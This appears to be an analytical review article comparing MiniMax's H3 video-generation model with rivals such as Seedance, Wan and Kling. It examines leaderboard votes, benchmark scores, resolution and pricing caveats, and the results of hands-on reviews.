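Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* reports that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 took first place in editing with sound later in August, scoring 1,189 ± 7 from 5,225 votes. Artificial Analysis, not Arena, runs the ranking, despite the article's title. If the score is right, Wan 3.0 was 57 points above H3's August 6 score and would win about 58% of votes against it.

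The report is plausible but unconfirmed. Atlas Cloud was selling Wan 3.0 at a discount at the time, and it took the figures from a "supplied" snapshot instead of the live list.

Artificial Analysis has changed its editing test since August, so neither company's score from then shows where it stands in editing today. The test now uses 217 source clips with sound, 89 of them new, and no longer includes scene-extension tasks. It also samples evenly across uses and kinds of edit, so being good at one common type of edit helps a model's score less.

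### How H3's positions changed in the autumn

On October 26, H3 was first in image-to-video with sound, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* shows:

| Place | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 ± 16 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 ± 15 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 ± 17 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 ± 17 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 ± 16 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 ± 17 |
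| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 ± 18 |

The top seven models are so close that their order is largely due to chance. H3 would win about 53% of votes against the seventh-place model, and Artificial Analysis estimated that H3's true rank was between first and sixth. The eighth model, FLUX 3, was 35 points further down, so the ranking does separate the top seven from the rest.

H3's score was 44 points lower in October than in August because Artificial Analysis had changed the model it fixes at 1,000 points from ByteDance's older Seedance 1.5 pro to Kling 3.0 Pro. But H3's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro grew from 112 points to 140 in that time.

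That comparison is only rough, because the August entry seems to have been H3's 2K version. Artificial Analysis listed MiniMax's 2K price next to it, while the October entry is explicitly 768p. H3 can do well in these votes at 768p.

The October rankings may also be out of date. By December 3, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the image-to-video test, with new prompts and a different selection of models.

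Arena's lists are more recent. On December 1, Arena (2026) ranked H3 eleventh in text-to-video, while Arena had it third in image-to-video:

| Model | Image-to-video | Text-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 (1st) | 1,541 (1st) |
| Kling 4.0 | 1,498 (2nd) | 1,505 (4th) |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,495 (3rd) | 1,456 (11th) |
| Seedance 2.5, 720p | 1,495 (4th) | 1,487 (6th) |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,483 (6th) | 1,476 (8th) |
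| Seedance 2.0, 720p | 1,479 (7th) | 1,480 (7th) |
| Gemini Omni Flash, first version | 1,466 (9th) | 1,511 (3rd) |

In text-to-video, H3 dropped from a tie for third place to eleventh, although its score barely changed, from 1,455 to 1,456. At least five of the ten models now ahead of it joined the list later. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the arrival of Seedance 2.5 to August 17, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to August 27 and Wan 3.0 to September 4. Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash followed after late October.

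In image-to-video, H3 has held up much better. Only those last two models are ahead of it, and the leader would win just 52% of votes against it, compared with 62% for the leader in text-to-video.

#### Why is H3 weaker from text alone?

On Arena in December, H3 led the first version of Gemini Omni Flash by 29 points in image-to-video but trailed it by 55 in text-to-video. On Artificial Analysis in August, the two models were almost level on both tasks.

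Resolution may be one reason. Arena lists a typical cost of $1.30 for an H3 clip in image-to-video and $0.80 in text-to-video. MiniMax charges exactly these prices for ten seconds at 2K and 768p, respectively, so Arena's voters probably saw lower-resolution H3 clips in text-to-video. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the 768p version did very well on Artificial Analysis in October, although that was with a starting image.

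The prompts may matter more. H3 works best with a long script, and Artificial Analysis turns on a model's prompt rewriting if the developer recommends it. Arena's visitors write their own prompts. If H3 received those prompts without H3-Context-IR's additions, it would have been at a disadvantage, especially when it had no picture to show what the scene looks like.

### What the votes leave out

#### Resolution and length

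The models compete at different resolutions. On the August image-to-video list, Seedance 2.0 was entered at 720p and Kling 3.0 at both 720p and 1080p, while H3 was probably at 2K. Artificial Analysis shrinks clips larger than 1080p before showing them, but never enlarges smaller ones. A widescreen 2K clip loses 44% of its pixels, so voters can't see all the fine detail that customers pay for.

Clips on Artificial Analysis last ten seconds, or less if a model can't make one that long. Veo 3.1 stops at eight. H3 can make clips of up to 15 seconds, but the rankings reflect neither the extra length nor any problems that appear after ten seconds.

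#### The tasks

None of the lists covers requests that combine several reference pictures, clips and recordings, although handling them is one of H3's main selling points. A score for animating a single picture is little help to a user who wants the singer from one file and the camera movement from another.

Some models also refuse part of the editing test, such as clips with real people or edits to speech. Artificial Analysis then scores them only on the prompts they completed and adds a note. This measures quality fairly but doesn't show how often a model refuses customers' requests.

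#### Taste

A vote doesn't record why someone preferred a clip. A voter may pick the one with better lighting even though the actor says the wrong line, and that vote counts the same as one based on the dialogue. Artificial Analysis tries to address this with its hints and separate rankings by use and ability. For a studio that makes talking-head videos, the dialogue ranking is a better starting point than the overall one.

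The two sites also have different voters. Arena's are whoever visits the site, but they judge results from their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. Artificial Analysis' checks remove careless voters, and perhaps also some with unusual taste. In August, the company still described its scores as based on user votes, but by late October only votes from its private evaluators counted on the lists with sound.

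Loudness can also influence votes. When Atlas Cloud ran one prompt through H3 and Veo, H3's soundtrack was about 13 dB louder. Artificial Analysis now adjusts every clip towards the same loudness so that no model wins by being louder. If it wasn't doing so in early August, some of H3's 145-point lead over Veo may have come from volume.

#### Confidence intervals

The published margins cover only the randomness of the votes. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent and acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow, because votes from the same person or on the same prompt can be related. For example, if ten people vote on the same pair of clips and H3's clip has a deformed hand, the same flaw can affect all ten votes, but the intervals treat them as independent.

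The intervals also don't account for how the results might change with other prompts, which is probably a larger source of error for someone with an unusual project.

#### Missing models

A model's rank depends on which other models are on the list. When H3 took first place in editing, the list had eight models and didn't include Veo 3.1. Seedance 2.5 came out around the same time as H3's weights, too late for H3's launch rankings. The two models were level on both sites' image-to-video lists in the autumn, so H3 might not have done as well at launch if ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 a month earlier.

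### Was H3 the first open model to top a video ranking?

The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* refers to the editing ranking on Artificial Analysis. The claim seems correct for rankings that include the leading closed models, and the change from earlier open models is large.

On June 16, six weeks before H3's launch, the best open model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, in 18th place out of 23. It had 976 points and the two leaders each had 1,211, so it would have won about one vote in five against either of them. The Decoder's *Wan2.2 A14B now leads the rankings for open source video models* had placed an older open model, Alibaba's Wan2.2 A14B, higher, at seventh in text-to-video and 14th in image-to-video.

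Another Alibaba model, HappyHorse 1.0, would have ranked first among open-weights models, ahead of H3, if Alibaba had released its weights in time. It led Artificial Analysis' rankings in the spring, and TensorFeed listed its weights as "pending" under Apache 2.0, a licence with few restrictions. But Artificial Analysis still didn't list it as an open-weights model in late August.

H3 is open only in a limited sense. MiniMax publishes its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the licence excludes several large markets and requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get separate permission for commercial use. The downloadable model is also only part of the system that voters judged in August. Atlas Cloud says they voted on 2K clips, and the 2K module is available only through MiniMax's own service.

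The October result is better evidence for people who run H3 themselves, because the winning entry was at 768p, the resolution that H3-Base produces. The entry probably still relied on H3-Context-IR, which isn't in the download. MiniMax strongly recommends using it, and Artificial Analysis follows the developer's advice on rewriting prompts.

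## Tests and reviews against rival models

Several groups have scored H3 and its rivals on fixed sets of tasks, and reviewers have run the same prompts through H3 and ByteDance's Seedance. H3 came first in two broad tests, one led by researchers at Alibaba, a competitor. The reviewers' verdicts were more mixed. In the most detailed hands-on comparison, H3's clips looked better, but Seedance's contained more of the shots the reviewer asked for.

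### SuperCLUE's image-to-video ranking

SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, updated its image-to-video ranking on October 23, 2026, with H3 in first place. Kuaikeji (快科技), in *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), reports these scores:

| Model | Basic ability | Applications | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 67.10 | 75.82 | 71.46 | 1st |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | – | – | 67.38 | Unranked |
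| Wan 3.0 | 68.51 | 64.75 | 66.63 | 2nd |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | – | – | 65.79 | Unranked |
| Seedance 2.5 | – | – | 64.63 | Joint 3rd |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | – | – | 64.06 | Joint 3rd |

SuperCLUE ranks only Chinese models and lists Gemini and Grok for comparison. It treats models less than a point apart as tied, so Seedance and Kling share third place.

The total is the average of the two halves. H3 led Wan 3.0 by 11 points on applications, but Wan was 1.4 points ahead on basic ability. Kuaikeji doesn't describe the tasks in either half, so it isn't clear what H3 does so much better.

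H3's lead over Seedance and Gemini is harder to interpret, because SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any task it can't complete. Some services reject pictures of real people, stop short of the required length or block a request during content review. Kuaikeji names Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 as examples. If all tasks count equally, then

score = share of tasks completed × average score on those tasks

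Refusals could explain H3's whole lead, but Kuaikeji doesn't say how many tasks each model failed to complete. If H3 completed every task and Seedance completed only 90%, their completed clips would have been equally good on average (64.63 ÷ 71.46 ≈ 0.90). The same would be true of Gemini if it completed 94%. In Artificial Analysis' blind votes three days later, H3 and Seedance 2.5 were practically level at animating a picture.

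A score of zero still makes sense for some customers. An agency that films real actors has no use for a model that rejects their photos, however good its other clips are. Kuaikeji's examples don't include Wan 3.0, so H3's lead over Wan more likely reflects the quality of the clips.

### A blind comparison by a competitor

Kandinsky Lab compared H3 with its own Kandinsky 6.0 Video Pro, an open model with 29 billion parameters that makes five-second clips with sound. Raters watched two clips made from the same prompt side by side, without knowing which model had made which. The lab randomised which clip appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the tasks. Raters could replay and pause both clips and zoom in on them.

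Raters first watched the clips with the sound off and compared visual appeal, artefacts such as extra fingers, realistic motion, camera movement and how well the picture matched the prompt. Then they turned the sound on and compared speech, synchronisation, audio quality and how well the sound matched the prompt. They also chose the clip that better met the user's request overall. When the clips started from an image, they also judged which one preserved it better.

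People could choose a tie on any question, and the lab used the majority answer for each pair. It collected at least about 200 comparisons per question. Unlike a single overall vote, the separate questions also show why people preferred a clip.

H3 won on most questions, both from text alone and from a starting image. According to *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, it had statistically significant leads in these areas:

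- visual quality and freedom from artefacts
- realistic motion
- matching the prompt in both picture and sound
- audio quality
- doing what the user wanted overall

The models were nearly even on camera movement when they worked from text, and most comparisons of speech and synchronisation ended in ties. These three results are based on less evidence because many prompts included no speech or camera movement.

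H3's win is more convincing because the lab that ran the test makes Kandinsky and had an interest in its own model winning. But Kandinsky isn't the strongest rival, and it also lost to Seedance 2.0 on the visual questions. The test used five-second clips, so it doesn't show how H3 would do at 15 seconds.

#### Speech

Kandinsky clearly beat Seedance 2.0 on speech quality but mostly tied with H3. This suggests that H3 generates better speech than Seedance 2.0, although the lab didn't compare those two directly.

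*ORAV*, the benchmark that mixes reference pictures, clips and recordings, supports the same conclusion. On requests that combine a subject with a speech recording, H3 would beat a randomly chosen opponent 77.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for Seedance 2.5. When the request also includes a movement to copy, Seedance 2.5 leads H3 by 73.4% to 53.6%. H3 ranks third overall, behind Seedance 2.5 and 2.0 but ahead of Wan 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni. Counting missing videos as losses doesn't change this order, so refusals don't explain it.

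Both results fit H3's high rank for voices and low rank for copied performances in *HumanCtrl-Bench*. H3 is worth trying for a talking presenter, but Seedance may make a better dance video.

### Cuts, pacing and transitions

*Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately H3 follows the cut times in a script. MiniMax hasn't published such a test. The paper's benchmark, CutCraft, has 295 detailed prompts for 15-second videos with two to six shots. Each prompt specifies how long the shots last, how the camera films them and how one leads to the next. It also specifies a type of montage, which is how the shots combine to tell a story or make a point. In a parallel montage, for example, the video alternates between two storylines that eventually meet.

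For each finished video, a program finds the cuts, and an AI model matches the resulting shots to the ones in the prompt, because the video model may have left out a shot or merged two. The researchers calculate 16 scores. Some come from direct measurements, such as the length of a shot, and others from an AI judge that answers questions about the video. To check six of the scores, eleven people with experience in film and video editing rated 640 of the videos. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.92 with the judge's.

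The table averages the scores within each of the paper's six groups and converts them to a 100-point scale:

| Group | H3 | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 78.2 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Rhythm and pacing | 72.6 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Montage | 50.2 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Transitions | 42.1 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 39.5 |
| Camera work and physical consistency | 66.6 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
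| Sound | 56.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 52.0 |
| Overall, as published | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 60.8 |

H3 has the highest overall score of the 13 models, but its lead over the two Seedance models is too small to matter much. The differences within the groups are more useful than the overall scores.

H3 is particularly good at timing. It scored 93.8 for making each shot the right length, compared with 84.8 for Seedance 2.5 and 73.9 for Seedance 2.0. It also scored 94.8 for producing the right number of shots, just behind Kling's 95.6. These scores are good evidence that H3 follows the cut times in its script. The researchers list H3 among commercial services, so they probably tested MiniMax's hosted version.

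Sound is H3's weak point here. It scored 60.3 for synchronisation within each shot, compared with 74.5 for Seedance 2.5. The small open models Ovi and MOVA scored about 86 but failed most of the editing tasks. Ovi often didn't produce the requested number of shots, and synchronising sound and picture is probably easier in a video with fewer cuts. That doesn't explain why H3 scored lower than Seedance 2.5, which also handled most of the shots correctly.

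#### Why transitions are difficult

Transitions were H3's lowest-scoring group. CutCraft scores three parts of each transition:

| What the model has to do | Example | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Link the two shots visually | A hand reaches for a door, and the next shot continues the movement from inside | 40.6 |
| Produce an optical effect | One picture dissolves into the next | 46.3 |
| Offset the sound from the cut | The next scene's traffic starts before its picture appears | 39.4 |

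Zeng and colleagues find that models often replace a requested effect with a plain cut, so a video can look smooth but lack the requested edit. The traffic example is a J-cut. In an L-cut, the old scene's sound continues over the new picture. Both require sound and picture to change at different moments, whereas a model that generates them together normally has to line them up.

Models also do better when events run continuously. H3 scored 58.4 on types of montage with one continuous chain of events but 42.8 on those that break up the chain, for instance by alternating between storylines. Scores also fall as the number of shots rises. H3's transition score fell from 54.2 for videos with two shots to 38.3 for those with five or six.

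The researchers improved the results by having an agent generate the shots separately and join them with ordinary editing operations. The agent makes each shot slightly longer than needed, so there is spare picture and sound to overlap. This raised Wan 2.7's score for optical effects from 35.5 to 66.6 and its score for sound offsets from 23.1 to 61.9, but its score for synchronisation within the shots fell from 43.6 to 27.7.

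They didn't try the agent with H3. H3 already follows shot lengths well, so its users could try the simpler method of asking for plain cuts and adding a dissolve or flash in an editing program. A J-cut is harder to add this way because the clip has no spare sound from before the second shot begins.

Seven of the twelve researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Wan and HappyHorse. Wan 2.7 finished seventh of the eight commercial models, so the test doesn't seem designed to favor Alibaba's products.

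### Following camera directions

*实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* is the most detailed hands-on comparison of H3 and Seedance 2.5. Huxiu (虎嗅网) published it on August 1, 2026, a day after both models came out. Huang Xiaoyi, who wrote it, gave both models the same long prompts and reference files.

In the hardest prompt, a fox in a natural history museum at midnight meets a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton that is waking up. The prompt specifies one unbroken 15-second take with five camera moves, starting with a dive through a hanging whale skeleton and ending with a fast pull-back.

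| Test | H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox in a museum | The room and the fox stay consistent, and there are no cuts. The opening dive is missing, and the fox never really runs. | Nearly all the camera moves appear, and the fox runs. The video has cuts, pillars vanish, and skeletons turn into live animals. |
| Drinks advert with a dancer who steps out of a can | The lighting is polished and the slogan is correct. The dance step is unclear, and the camera ends on the wrong can. | The lighting is plainer and the dance step is also wrong. The dancer changes from flat to solid more accurately, and the camera ends on the right can. |
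| Robot filmed by four synchronised cameras | All four pictures show the same view. | The views differ, but the robot and its movements barely match the prompt. |

Huang concluded that H3 was better at giving a video a coherent, cinematic look, while Seedance was better at carrying out the listed shots. Both models failed the robot test.

This appears to conflict with the results from CutCraft, where H3 scored higher than Seedance 2.5 for carrying out the events in each shot (81.5 against 76.6) and for using the requested camera settings (59.2 against 54.4). *ORAV* also ranks H3 first on tasks where a reference clip supplies the camera movement.

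The length of each take may explain the difference. CutCraft assigns one set of camera directions to each shot, and H3 can begin the next shot after a cut, while the museum prompt has five different moves in a single shot. In the H3-World tests, the original H3 also had trouble when the camera had to change direction. People who need several camera moves will probably get better results by spreading them over several shots.

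Huang's comparison also shows only one result per model for each prompt. Seedance ran through Xiaoyunque, an AI agent for making videos, which may have reworked the prompts before they reached the model. Seedance's clips were at 720p, so Huang warned against attributing all the difference in sharpness to the models.

H3 came out ahead in another early test of following instructions. On launch day, Leiphone (雷峰网) published *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, which shows the results of a prompt in which two magicians swap suit colours in a cloud of smoke but keep the same gloves, while the red curtain behind them turns blue. The caption describes H3's success rate as very high and Seedance as slightly worse, but doesn't give the number of runs. The prompt is a demanding test of details but requires no complicated camera work.

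#### Guidance from a simple 3D scene

If a text prompt doesn't produce a complicated movement, a film-maker can supply a rough 3D version of the scene. *ClayBench* (2026) tests this method with previews, called clays, that a coding agent builds. H3, Seedance 2.0 and Kling 4.0 scored within three points of one another when given only a picture and a text prompt. With a clay added, Seedance led H3 by 9.8 points.

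The clays helped every model, but not equally:

| Model | Gain from adding a clay |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 2 to 7 points |
| Kling 4.0 | 7 to 9 points |
| Seedance 2.0 | 10 to 16 points |

The three kinds of clay in the study gave almost the same results with H3, so making a different kind is unlikely to help much.

These results conflict with *OmniVBench*, where Li and colleagues found H3 ahead of Seedance 2.0 on references such as line drawings and grey 3D shapes. They prepared the requests with H3-Context-IR, which may have helped H3 use the shapes as intended. *ClayBench* used the downloadable weights, possibly without that step, so its result is more relevant to people who run H3 themselves.

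### On-screen text and motion graphics

None of the tests above scores on-screen text separately, so the evidence comes from reviews. They generally praise H3's titles and other large text, but those that mention small print are less enthusiastic about it.

Jinduan (锦缎), in *试用了H3之后，我们确信MiniMax这回要好起来了* (2026; roughly, "After trying H3, we're convinced MiniMax is going to be all right this time"), rates H3 above Seedance 2.0 at keeping complicated text stable and blending it into the picture. The article includes a sample video but no matching one from Seedance. Jinduan spends much of the article arguing that MiniMax's shares deserve a higher value. The article appeared at 1:38 p.m. on launch day, so the writers may have had early access, though they don't mention any.

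Keeping text stable is hard because every letter has to hold its shape while the camera and objects move. Viewers notice a wobbling letter more easily than a wobbling leaf, which can look natural. Leiphone's launch-day article singles out film titles, product interfaces and animated posters as H3's strengths, again without measurements.

China.com's (中华网) *MiniMax H3的区别？实测分析* (2026) tested H3 on videos with more visible text. The reviewer asked for a sports car maker's home page, with a navigation bar, a huge headline, two buttons and information that changes as the page scrolls. All the requested words were correct and in the right places. In a second video, of a presenter selling products, some of the small text had faults. The article advertises PixPix, a site that sells access to both H3 and Seedance, so its report of faults in small text is more informative than its praise.

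This pattern fits the results of Atlas Cloud's coffee-bottle test, in which the small print was unreadable at 768p, and Huang's drinks advert, in which the slogan came out correctly. H3 seems a good choice for an advertiser who wants a headline, but a list of ingredients would need careful checking.

#### Drawing on real footage

H3 can generate motion graphics (animated titles, logos and drawings) as part of a video. Designers usually add these in a program such as Adobe After Effects. Leiphone describes a test in which the developer @hasantoxr used H3 to add glowing hand-drawn lines to real footage. He specified their path in words, and the lines matched the lighting of the scene.

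The PixPix reviewer had similar success overlaying drawings and writing on a realistic scene and animating a plain logo. Jinduan generated the opening of a mystery in the style of a British comic, with a song, on the first attempt.

These examples were all selected because they worked. H3 also regenerates the footage under the drawing, so a designer who needs the original footage unchanged is still better off adding the graphics in After Effects.

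### Realism and physical events

Zhidongxi (智东西) tested H3 on August 3, without a rival model for comparison, and found its natural scenery more convincing than its buildings. In a 15-second aerial video, the snowy mountains and grassland looked real and the camera moved naturally, but a temple looked obviously AI-generated. One reason may be that small errors are easier to see in a temple's straight lines and repeated parts than in a mountain, which can have almost any shape.

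Zhidongxi also asked H3 for an advert for a milk tea and a video game. H3 produced six shots in a sensible order and with a consistent style, but showed the shop assistant handing over the tea twice. CutCraft's scores for the number and length of shots wouldn't reflect this mistake, because a shot that repeats an action can still be the right length.

H3's physical realism looked worse in Leiphone's *给 AI 一张陶罐碎片图，它能还原破裂过程吗？*, published on September 1. Wu Haiming, who also wrote the July article, ran H3 on a local server with one RTX A6000 and compared it with Seedance 2.0 Fast. He supplied a picture of a broken clay pot from the anime series *Detective Conan* and asked for a video of how it broke. In the prompt, a cat comes in through a high window, knocks the pot off its stand and escapes.

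| | H3, run locally | Seedance 2.0 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a 10-second clip | 54 min 4 s | 3 min 23 s |
| The collision | It isn't clear whether the cat touches the pot | The cat visibly knocks the pot over |
| Overall look | Slightly animated | Close to real footage |
| Main faults | The opening sounds don't match the cat's movements, and its escape is unclear | The cat seems to push the pot on purpose |

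The pot breaks in both clips, but only Seedance's shows a convincing cause. This matters for an accident reconstruction and much less for a comedy sketch. In an earlier run, Wu found that H3 preserved the pot's colours, broken edges and animated style well. The anime reference may therefore have made H3's later clip look less realistic, although Seedance produced a more photographic result from the same picture.

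Wu made only one clip with each model, and the local version of H3 doesn't include MiniMax's 2K step. Wu acknowledges that the long generation time reflects the hardware more than the model.

Other reviewers also noticed weaknesses in physical action. The PixPix article says H3's fight scenes were a pleasant surprise but not as good as Seedance's. Leadde, another company blog, reports that Curious Refuge's hands-on tests found impressive results but also physics errors and artefacts.

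H3 did better in the larger tests. Kandinsky Lab's raters preferred its motion, and it scored 84.7 on CutCraft for physical consistency between shots, almost the same as Seedance 2.5 and slightly more than Seedance 2.0 and Kling. But that score also covers things like whether a coat keeps its colour after a cut, while in Wu's scene the cat has to hit the pot and make it fall. Zhao and colleagues found H3 unreliable when it had to infer such events itself. They tested no rivals, so Wu's comparison, though limited to one scene, is more direct evidence that Seedance handles these events better.

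### English-language reviews with clips

English-language reviews let readers watch the results for themselves, but most come from companies that sell video models or access to them.

*MiniMax H3 vs Seedance 2.5*, from the commercial video platform Morphic, shows clips the two models made from the same brief side by side, with categories for cinematic realism, live-action performance and anime. It suggests what to look for in each, such as whether a face changes as the head turns. The H3 clips are at 2K and the Seedance clips at 720p, which Morphic points out accounts for some of H3's extra sharpness. A viewer can compare the models' motion and acting fairly by watching both clips in a small window.

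PixVerse makes its own video model and also sells access to H3. Its *MiniMax H3 vs. Seedance 2.0* describes a test in which both models make 15-second clips from the same prompts and reference files. The prompts come from published H3 examples, which probably favors H3 because such examples tend to show a model at its best. Seedance again runs at 720p. The prompts have no scripted dialogue, so the test doesn't cover speech, one of H3's stronger areas.

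The company's other article, *MiniMax H3 Review*, shows six clips made by MiniMax instead of testing the model. It warns that the clips don't show how likely readers are to get similar results with their own material. That warning applies to every launch video, but many reviews leave it out.

Dreamina's *MiniMax H3 Review* recommends H3 for short clips and for developers but prefers Seedance 2.5 overall. Dreamina is part of CapCut, which belongs to ByteDance, the maker of Seedance. The review's main argument is that Seedance users can do a wider range of production work in one official interface. This may be true and a reason to choose Seedance, but it doesn't show that Seedance's videos are better.

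Willison is an exception, with a clip from his own laptop and no model to sell, but he didn't compare H3 with a rival.

### How many attempts does a good clip take?

Most of these reviews show one clip per prompt, so readers can't tell how often a customer would have to try again, which affects the price of a usable clip. If H3 gets a shot right once in four attempts, a usable 15-second clip at 2K costs $7.80 instead of $1.95. A rival that charges twice as much per attempt but succeeds half the time would cost the same.

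DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, from November 15, sets out to judge models on speed and failed attempts as well as quality. It covers Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, but not H3. Vidu Q4 Preview came out on October 8, and the full release of Kling 4.0 on October 15. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on November 5. Most hands-on reviews of H3 date from its first week, when the main alternative was Seedance.
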